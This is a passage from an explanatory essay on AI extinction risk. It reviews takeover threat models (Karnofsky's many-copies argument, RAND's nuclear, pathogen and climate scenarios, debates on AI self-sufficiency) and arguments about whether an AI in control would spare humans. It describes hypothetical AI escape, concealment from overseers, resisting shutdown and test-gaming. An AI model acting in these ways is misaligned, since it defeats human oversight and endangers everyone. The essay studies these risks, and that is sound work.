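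Beckstead puts runaway AI among the "overkill" scenarios, along with an alien invasion. He thinks such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors". Turchin and Green are less certain. They think a hostile AI might decide that seeking out small groups in remote places would take too many resources if those groups posed no immediate risk to it, but add that it could decide differently later.

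Human history shows how even remote islands might be searched. Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, is one of the most remote islands in the world, yet the Allies sent cruisers there in the Second World War to check whether Germans were hiding on it. They had ships to spare and a reason to look. As an AI's industry grew, sending a drone to each of the world's million or so islands would take a smaller share of its resources, and even a weak reason might then be enough.

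If the invented numbers in the earlier example are any guide, hiding one group well might help more than doubling the number of groups. With 200 ordinary groups instead of 100, the chance that all of them died in three independent rounds would fall only from 90 to 82 per cent. Hiding one of the original 100 groups well would reduce it to 25 per cent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that continuously staffed, self-sufficient underground refuges might offer some protection against a deliberate pursuer. Such refuges would presumably also have to be secret, and even a secret refuge would fail if the AI made the whole planet uninhabitable.

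Some people hope a settlement on Mars would solve this problem. In 2012, Elon Musk described his plan for one to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to Gizmodo's retelling of a New York Times story, Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers and destroy humanity there too. Musk had apparently not thought of this, and soon afterwards invested in DeepMind.

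Settling other planets helps most against disasters that affect only one planet, such as an asteroid impact. Ord thinks that misaligned AI is one of the few risks that are "almost completely correlated" between planets, so that if it affected one it would probably affect them all. Matthew Rendall quotes this in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) but doubts that it is true of AI. An AI that spread as information would need a receiver, so a settlement that refused all messages from Earth might keep it out.

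That would stop an AI from arriving by radio, but not by spacecraft. Settlers on Mars would also be easier to kill than people on Earth, because they would live in sealed buildings and depend on machines for air. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics notes that, for dangers a refuge can keep out, a bunker would be far cheaper than a Mars settlement. The settlers' best protection might be that they were too few and too far away to be worth attacking. But the same is true of people on a remote island, and an AI that wanted all the material it could reach would eventually want Mars too.

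## What an AI would need to kill everyone

Before an AI could hunt down survivors or cover the planet with factories, it would have to overcome the people trying to stop it. Superintelligence would make this much easier but may not be necessary, since a very large number of AI systems, each about as capable as a person, might also succeed.

### Many copies of a human-level AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AI systems work together to attack people, and leaves aside why they would. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

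His estimate of their numbers relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Computer scientists measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single sums such as multiplying two numbers. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and that each copy would then need 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing power that trained the AI could therefore run it for a very long time:

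10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

If the training took one year, the same computers could run about 300 million copies at once for the next year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, so there might soon be billions of copies.

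The estimate is very rough. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and that running a copy would take about a tenth of the computing power in the central estimate of Cotra's report. Replacing only the second assumption with her central estimate would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million. But her central estimate of the computing power needed for training is also higher than his, and Karnofsky says that using all her central assumptions would give more copies than he estimated.

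A large population of AI systems wouldn't necessarily defeat humanity, just as the more than 300 million people in the United States couldn't conquer the rest of the world if they could act only by e-mail. Karnofsky replies that by the time so many AI systems existed, people would probably have given them a role throughout the economy, perhaps including control of robots and weapons. The systems would still need somewhere to run where nobody could unplug them. He suggests that they might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do its work.

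He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. AI systems might act like people in a revolution, who often avoid hopeless attacks on the government until they see a chance to win together, and then the fighting spreads quickly. Keeping the number of AI systems low might not be enough either, because one that escaped could rent or break into other people's computers and copy itself.

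The argument depends most on the assumption that the AI systems would cooperate with each other, including any that people relied on for defence. Copies of a single model might well cooperate, because they would probably have similar goals, but it is less clear that models from rival companies would.

Even if Karnofsky is right that AI could defeat humanity, defeating humanity is not the same as killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step towards extinction doesn't show that an AI could complete the rest. An AI might start a catastrophe and stop people from containing it, yet still fail to kill the scattered survivors.

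### What superintelligence would add

Karnofsky also summarises the more familiar argument, which relies on what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". A superintelligence might design better AI, break into computers worldwide, manipulate people, make a lot of money, plan better than any human and invent new weapons.

Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could do some of this too, since human scientists, hackers and investors already do. A superintelligence might need fewer copies and less help from other AI systems. It might also do things that no number of ordinary experts could, such as inventing ways to reach people in bunkers or to manage without human workers.

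These possibilities make extinction easier to imagine but harder to assess. Researchers can compare a population of human-level AIs with armies, companies and scientific institutes, but they have no similar comparison for a weapon that only a superintelligence could invent. Critics such as Xing therefore ask for a chain of physical evidence.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Researchers at RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, tried to assess the physical steps an AI would have to take. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong.

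In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a study of whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors didn't count as success. The team examined nuclear weapons, disease and deliberate changes to the climate.

RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have just over 12,000 warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, there would be too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. As in the studies of nuclear winter, billions might die, but some people would probably survive.

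Disease was harder to rule out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the researchers thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill all but about one in every 1.7 million people. But the researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, and that an AI could help spread them around the world.

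In RAND's wargames, the main obstacle to killing everyone was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find another way to reach them. The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

In the climate scenario, an AI that sped up ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The researchers concluded that releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they weren't sure what an AI would contribute to the threat.

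These results are more worrying than you might expect from the article's subtitle, "A little math tells us it wouldn't be that easy". The team rejected only the nuclear scenario. They also warned that someone might combine several methods, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

They identified four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
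- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep working without people to support it

In their view, an AI that lacked even one of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

### Taking control before killing anyone

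The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on these dangers, objected that the study gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only those three methods. A defender of the study could reply that even a superintelligence has to obey the laws of physics, and that nobody can test a method that nobody has described, though neither side has proved its case.

The Observatory's other, more useful objection is that people who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered and was occupied. That was one death for every 7,800 people. The same share of today's world population is about a million people, far fewer than an AI would have to kill in any of RAND's scenarios. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method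 and at any pace.

The comparison makes conquest look too easy. German troops had already invaded, and many Dutch soldiers had died in the days before the bombing. The Dutch government escaped to London and kept fighting from abroad. Also, people surrender because they expect to live. If they knew that an AI meant to kill them all, they would have little reason to give up, although the AI wouldn't have to tell them.

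The occupation also shows that control can make mass murder much easier. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, using registers and officials that they couldn't have used without ruling the country. Even with that control, they didn't find everyone in five years, and about a quarter survived, many of them in hiding.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could cause extinction in a world where people could still detect and resist it. The Observatory asks what an AI could do after it had defeated them. Such a victory would change what RAND's four requirements involve:

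| Requirement | Before a takeover | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Needed in all of RAND's scenarios | Not needed if the AI's industry ruins what people need to live |
| Control of physical systems | The AI has to gain it | The AI already has much of it |
| Persuasion and concealment | Needed to avoid being stopped | Much less important |
| Survival without people | Needed before the attack stops human workers maintaining the AI | Needed before the last essential workers die |

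RAND's team thought that nobody could cause extinction by heating the planet unintentionally, because the project would be enormous and would have to stay hidden. After an AI takeover, the project would no longer have to be hidden, and the heat could be a side effect of the AI's industry.

But the Observatory's reply assumes that the AI has already taken over, which would be extremely difficult. It gives a good reason to think that an AI in control could eventually kill everyone if it wanted to, but a much weaker reason to think that an AI could gain control. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, it mostly supports a high *e*, the chance that a global catastrophe leads to human extinction.

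### An AI that still needs people

Today's AI systems couldn't keep running for long after human extinction. They run in data centres that need electricity, cooling and repairs, all of which depend on people. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers thought that if an AI caused a sufficiently deadly pandemic, the infrastructure it depended on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI might then stop working before it reached the isolated communities.

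Some sceptics regard this as a strong reason to doubt that AI could cause extinction. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, describes one speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI that can maintain and reproduce itself. The speaker argues that a superintelligence that destroyed civilisation before then would die out, and some humans would outlive it.

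An AI that attacked too soon, because it misjudged its own needs or didn't care whether it survived, could kill billions of people. But unless its first attack killed everyone, it probably couldn't kill the survivors.

A more patient AI could wait until it no longer needed people. Cotra, who now works at the AI-testing non-profit METR, discusses this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need chips and power stations, and robots to build and repair them. She argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us".

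AI systems might be able to take over much sooner. Cotra thinks they could plausibly control the world while humans still did essential physical work. Human rulers have often depended on the people they oppressed. So an AI's dependence on workers might keep those workers alive but not free, and that protection would end once the AI no longer needed them.

It also wouldn't protect everyone. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. An AI that needed that many workers would presumably also need people to feed and care for them. If it needed only a thousand, it could kill almost everyone else, which would already count as extinction in some forecasting studies.

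Cotra also worries about small numbers of helpers because a few hundred frightened or willing people would be much easier for an AI to find and hide than millions. Governments might notice if it tried to force millions of people to work for it.

### How soon could machines manage alone?

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. Lee, who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

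Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that the robots mainly need better AI. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate. A human hand can feel an object and pick it up without crushing it, and the human body can repair itself and work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week could not replace a worker.

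Experience with simpler machines has made Lee cautious. Six years before the conversation, he visited Starship, a company whose small robots delivered lunches along pavements. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, reliability and low profits slowed their spread.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If factories made 10,000 suitable robots this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. This assumes that today's robots are good enough, which Lee doubts, and that none wear out. Output might grow faster if robots helped build the factories.

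A lack of practical knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because the workers knew many things about particular machines that nobody had written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

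Companies could build most of the self-sufficient industry an AI would need by automating to save money, so the AI might not have to build it in secret. Cotra also thinks that superintelligent AI might not need humanoid robots, because it could invent tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps with biological parts. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks it could take decades.

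If AI and robots did learn to do all the necessary work, their industry could grow quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculated the possible growth rate from US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. A fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

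Binder's calculation assumes AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, and he doesn't think current systems are close to that. Even with such AI, robots would be scarce at first. He expects production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years, while electricity generation would take about four years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar also conclude in *The Industrial Explosion* that robot factories could copy themselves about once a year, though they call their work a rough research note. They expect an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. During this stage, AI might have enormous industrial power but still need people.

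An industry could also be almost entirely automatic, and growing very fast, long before its AI could safely kill everyone. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in every 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Relying on people for those tasks would therefore limit growth only modestly. But if one of the tasks was repairing power lines, an AI that had killed all the repairers would eventually lose its electricity.

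### What present systems can and cannot do

In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra says that removing all the humans from any major part of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters make farms far more productive, but the farms wouldn't produce any food if nobody operated the machines.

Research on AI itself may be the first exception. Cotra suspects, though she isn't sure, that AI agents continuing this research alone today would get stuck within weeks. She expects that to change within a couple of years, and thinks AI could then speed up its own development and learn the physical skills it lacks. Lee's experience with delivery robots is a reason to expect learning the physical skills to take longer.

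Present systems also seem unable to take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, current systems lack the capabilities to cause this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the experts disagree widely about the future, and some consider loss of control implausible.

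According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report also finds that it remains unclear how much AI increases the real danger from weapons, because making them involves practical difficulties that information alone doesn't remove.

In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gave the same assessment of loss of control. It cites the February report, so it isn't independent confirmation. But it also describes growing evidence that AI systems have some of the abilities needed to escape human control. Researchers have tested whether systems can copy themselves, resist being shut down and improve the software around them. These experiments measure separate abilities and don't show that any current system could combine them to take over.

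The attack on Hugging Face came five months after the February report, but breaking into one company is far from controlling the world's armies or power stations. Axios lists abilities that would have to improve a great deal first, including long-term planning, hiding actions from people and resisting shutdown.

Tests could underestimate some of these abilities, such as planning or hacking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. But to survive without people, an AI would also need millions of robots and the mines and factories that supply them, which would be much harder to hide.

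## Whether an AI in control would spare anyone

Suppose an AI has taken over, runs its own industry and no longer needs people. It could kill everyone, but it might not, just as humans could wipe out horses but haven't.

Most researchers who have argued about this accept that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them. Most also accept that sparing people would take very little of its resources. They disagree about whether it would have even a slight reason to do so.

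### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argues that an AI indifferent to humans would destroy all life that began on Earth, partly because living things contain energy it could use to think or build slightly faster. He recalls, from an old calculation he hadn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight from the same area. The AI could also use the material that living things are made of. Soares quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

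People often answer that there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system. Soares replies that the AI can harvest both the Sun and the living world, as long as each yields more energy than it takes to collect. Harvesting the Sun would kill people anyway, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

Soares also thinks people would remain a danger to the AI, because if they had built one superintelligence, they might build another that could threaten it. He expects that killing people would be easier for an AI than monitoring them all while they tried to evade it. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that running the guards would take few resources even compared with feeding the person.

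The number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and Soares says the remaining ones are here because some people enjoy having them. Cows are still useful, but he suspects their numbers might also collapse once people can grow meat in laboratories. Similarly, people might be useful to an AI until it could turn their atoms into something more useful. After that, people would survive only if the AI valued them for their own sake.

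This argument is about what an indifferent AI would do, and Soares acknowledged several times in the discussion that it doesn't show an AI would be indifferent.

### When people intend the killing

AI could contribute to human extinction even if no AI decided to kill anyone. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI is involved and all or almost all humans die by who intended the killing: a state, another institution, a few individuals, an AI or no one. It illustrates each case with a story.

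In the unintentional scenario, robots win legal rights, take most jobs and become most of the world's consumers. Farmland then earns more from solar panels than from crops, and people starve because they can't compete for food. Not all the deaths are unintentional, though, since the machines also kill humans who protest violently.

In the story about states, countries program fleets of drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Each retaliation crosses another line, so the drones keep fighting as the countries' populations die. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a lethal disease. It keeps the vaccine to protect its staff and to use in negotiations, but the negotiations fail. In the story about individuals, small groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in realistic simulations until it works.

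The last story is about an AI takeover. Some humans side with the AI systems, and after a war the survivors live pleasantly under AI control. Meanwhile, the AI systems build a robot economy that doesn't need people. They then harvest the living world, including the humans, for materials and fuel.

Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as possibilities and give no probabilities. The stories in which people start the killing mostly end with "almost all" or "most" humans dead, and the robotics company's vaccinated staff would presumably survive. If machines ran the world by then, the survivors' fate would depend on whether the machines had any reason to spare them.

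### The cost of sparing humanity

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, while Soares's argument seemed to him to suggest something like 99 per cent. His main objection was that Soares hadn't considered how little an AI would gain by killing people.

He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The fraction is so small because he counts everything the AI could ever reach, including other galaxies, as part of its resources.

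Sparing people would hinder the AI mostly by delaying it, since it would have to slow its industry to avoid ruining the environment. Christiano thinks such damage is a more important and more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by "more like a month than a year".

An AI that set out into space later would reach fewer galaxies, because the universe's expansion is moving distant ones permanently out of reach. But Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, estimates that even with a delay of about a year, the AI would probably lose well under a billionth of what it could otherwise reach.

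The energy in living things would add much less than this. Guarding against people would also take few resources. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion using far less than a trillionth of its resources.

If sparing people would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources, a very weak preference could decide whether it does so. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano points out that people would spend much more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. But a weak preference for people to die would be just as decisive, so he thinks the argument should be about which small preferences an AI would have.

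In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky does a similar calculation and is much less hopeful. About 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, so an AI that enclosed the Sun and left a gap for us would give up that share of its energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods billionaire, is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI wouldn't leave us the sunlight just because it would lose so little, any more than Arnault would send you $77 just because he can afford to.

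It also would not help much if he gave money away at random. He could make only about two billion gifts of $77, and there are many more possible things to spend that money on.

Yudkowsky is responding to the claim that AI will leave us alone because the solar system is so big. He is right that an AI would need some reason to spare us, however few resources that took. But Christiano makes a different argument. He thinks an AI might well have a weak reason to spare people, and that a weak reason would be enough because sparing them would take so few resources. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

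According to Greenblatt, the way of sparing people that would take the most resources is preserving the Earth's environment. An AI could instead let the oceans boil and keep people in shelters. Or it could scan their brains and keep them only as "uploads", digital copies that run on a computer, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. An AI that cared only slightly about people might choose uploading, which many people would regard as death.

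### War, weakness and odd preferences

Christiano thinks an AI could kill people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all, but he considers several other causes of death more likely. He thinks the most likely is conflict between powerful AI systems. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to the AI systems as a group, but it could decide which of them won a war, so each might seize whatever it could and ignore the damage to the Earth.

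Soares doubts there would be a long struggle, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead. If he is right, people are much less likely to die in the way Christiano considers most probable. The AI would then be secure enough to lose little by sparing them, and their survival would depend mainly on whether it wanted to.

A weak AI might kill people before it had secured control. It might threaten mass killing to make governments surrender, and then carry out the threat. It might also have no reliable way to stop people fighting back except to kill them. One reader of Greenblatt's notes argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AI, so releasing a deadly virus once it had enough robots would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

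Greenblatt replied that mass killing could also provoke a stronger response, and that the AI might do better to gain power gradually. He noted that in the *AI 2027* scenario, killing people at the end hardly improves the AI's chances of keeping control.

He was also moderately persuaded by a comparison with coups, which usually kill only a small share of a country's population. Other readers objected that the leaders of a coup want people to rule, and that mass murder can bring sanctions that stop them selling their country's oil or minerals. An AI with its own industry would have neither reason to spare people.

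An AI's strength affects its motives as well as its abilities. A weak AI has more reason to kill people, because they threaten it, but it is less able to reach the last survivors. A strong AI could reach them, but they threaten it less. A struggle for control could therefore kill billions of people without causing extinction.

An AI might also have preferences that people couldn't survive. Christiano suggests it might want to turn the Earth specifically into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike humans. Greenblatt thinks training might leave an AI with a strange wish about humans, because so much of it concerns them. For example, the AI might want to alter their minds until they approved of everything it did. He considers this unlikely because he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific.

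### Would an AI care even slightly?

Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy, like human preferences. He sees many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He can understand someone putting the chance of this as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even slightly about people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He refers to the "orthogonality thesis", the idea that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so an AI wouldn't become kind simply by becoming clever. He also refers to the "fragility of value", the idea that a goal can be close to what people want and still lead to a future they would hate.

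An AI might learn to enjoy helpful conversations with people. While it was weak, it would need people for those conversations. Once superintelligent, it might be able to build something it enjoyed talking to more than people. One of Greenblatt's readers similarly noted that a soft toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet.

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something similar to humans. But he doesn't count replacing us with an improved version as sparing us. He compares this to people who decide to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They might change the animals so much that the result would only be a copy of nature, designed to suit human tastes.

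The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of niceness that would avoid this problem. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (Clippy is an imaginary AI that cares only about paperclips), he imagines waking up in an alien civilisation with the power to kill everyone in it. A nice person wouldn't do so, even though the aliens wanted different things. They would only have to be unwilling to kill those who were already there, even if they didn't think that a universe with these aliens was better than any other.

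If an AI had this kind of restraint, it might leave people alone even if it would never have created them. Yudkowsky thinks such niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI won't have it by default in any form we would like. Carlsmith accepts that Yudkowsky may be right.

Greenblatt thinks an AI could easily acquire some respect for the wishes of existing beings, even if companies trained it only to be a good product. Several readers were unconvinced, and one complained that Greenblatt was generalising from a single example, humans. Another doubted that even humans have this respect. This reader imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely wanted to turn themselves and their children into paperclips, and predicted that many people would demand that we stop them by force.

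A separate objection is that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of your wealth on it. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and both sell for the same price, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 per cent of it on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a living Earth to a dead one, but always prefer what it could do with one more galaxy to keeping Earth alive.

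Sparing people also looks like a much larger sacrifice in absolute terms. Another reader estimated that future computers using the matter needed to support one person could do as much calculation in one second as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years.

Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that cared enough to give up a small share of its resources, however rich it became. He thinks most people care in roughly this way and would refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet in exchange for an extra galaxy. This reply answers the objection, but it assumes more than "slight caring" suggests.

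A reader on Redwood Research's site illustrated what such goals might look like. Suppose an AI values killing a living human at -1, whatever humans would do with a star at +10, and what the AI could do with that star at +1,000. It would give up nearly eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it wouldn't give those people a single star to use as they liked.

The same reader put the chance that training would produce such goals at only about 1 per cent. People who could make an AI care about them this precisely would probably also have prevented the takeover. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from an AI that has taken over than from AI in general. The argument is weaker if it is much easier to train an AI to care a little about people than to obey them.

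### Trade as a reason to spare people

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive if it gained something in return. The simplest possibility is that people could work for it. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky imagines two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades them for Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

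But the example assumes that both countries will go on existing. It doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land. An AI would gain more by trading with people only if they produced more for it than it could produce with the same land and sunlight. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often no longer worth the cost of their hay.

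As an AI spread through space, it might meet aliens who cared about what happened to humans and would offer it resources in exchange for living ones. An AI that thought this could happen might keep some people alive to trade.

The payment might even come from a civilisation that the AI could never contact. Each side would act on a prediction of what the other will do. Philosophers call this *acausal trade* because neither side causally affects the other.

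Suppose a distant civilisation has built AI safely and has plenty of resources. It doesn't want people elsewhere to die in AI takeovers, and it understands AI well enough to predict which systems would spare people as part of a trade. It decides to make some paperclips on behalf of any distant AI that wants paperclips and would spare people in return.

Now suppose an AI that wants paperclips takes over the Earth. It can't see this civilisation, but it concludes that such civilisations probably exist and can predict its choices. It spares people because doing so means more paperclips in the universe, although it will never see the extra ones. The bargain works only if the AI cares about distant paperclips and each side can predict the other well.

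In a related argument, a civilisation that had kept control of its AI could simulate many worlds in which an AI had just taken over, and reward each simulated AI that spared people. A real AI that had taken over might not be able to tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Matolcsi (2024) defends both kinds of argument in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom later discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture".

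An AI might spare people because it could be in a simulation where it would be rewarded for doing so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that sparing people would take a billionth of its resources and that it sees a one in a thousand chance that it is in such a simulation. It would come out ahead on average if the reward was worth more than a millionth of its resources.

Matolcsi was replying to Soares, who thinks people expect far too much from such bargains. Soares argues that an AI would spare people only if that got it more of what it wanted, not out of gratitude or a general spirit of cooperation. The people who built the AI couldn't tell whether it would keep its promise or was only pretending, so someone else would have to give it something in return for sparing people.

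Soares doubts that many civilisations would offer an AI resources in exchange for sparing people elsewhere. A civilisation that cared about people could use its resources to create good lives at home. If it did want to help others, it would have a vast number of possible causes to choose from, and it might have to trade with AI systems with very different goals. If humanity nearly always loses control of AI, there might also be too few versions of humanity that kept control to rescue all the others.

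Defenders reply that the arrangement would be like insurance. Before civilisations know whether they will control their AI, they could all benefit from a rule that the successful ones rescue the rest. A critic answered that humanity might look like too great a risk to include, just as nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker. Defenders respond that reckless civilisations could contribute more. If sparing people takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, even a much larger contribution might be manageable.

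A buyer might also prefer stored brain scans to living people, or want humans kept in a comfortable zoo. Someone else might offer more for an outcome that people would hate. Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something about as bad for people as killing them. The AI would also have to think of such deals before it killed everyone, although scanning their brains first might be enough.

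Nobody can test whether distant civilisations would make these bargains, and it is hard to know what an AI would think of them. But they matter a great deal to the more hopeful estimates. When a reader asked, Greenblatt guessed that 60 per cent of his hope came from trade and 40 per cent from kindness.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In his 2025 notes, which he called "pretty low-effort", Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AI has seized effectively all power and asks how many of the people then alive would die. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them into a very different person without their consent, or uploads them when they wouldn't accept this even after thinking it over. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

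His central estimate is that about half of all people would die on average, with about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. The subtitle on Redwood Research's site is "Large fractions of people will die, but literal human extinction seems unlikely". He considers three causes of these deaths.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
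| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The figures for the takeover itself apply to cases where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Together, the three causes give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points to the average share of people killed.

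The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how likely an AI is to have a reason to spare people. Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a small one, whether from kindness or trade. He then gives a 20 per cent chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough. The AI might be too impatient, or be in a race with other AI systems. It might also never get round to it, since people and organisations are bad at pursuing very minor goals even when they are cheap. The chance that a small reason exists and is enough is therefore:

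0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or about 70 per cent

He raises this slightly because the AI might have a stronger reason to spare people, or might not want to expand its industry quickly. That leaves about a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

He has changed his estimates several times. In the discussion below Soares's post, he first gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. He thought it would kill everyone in two-thirds of those cases, which implies about a 33 per cent chance of extinction. He later lowered the 50 per cent figure to about 20 per cent, so his estimate for extinction must then have been below 20 per cent.

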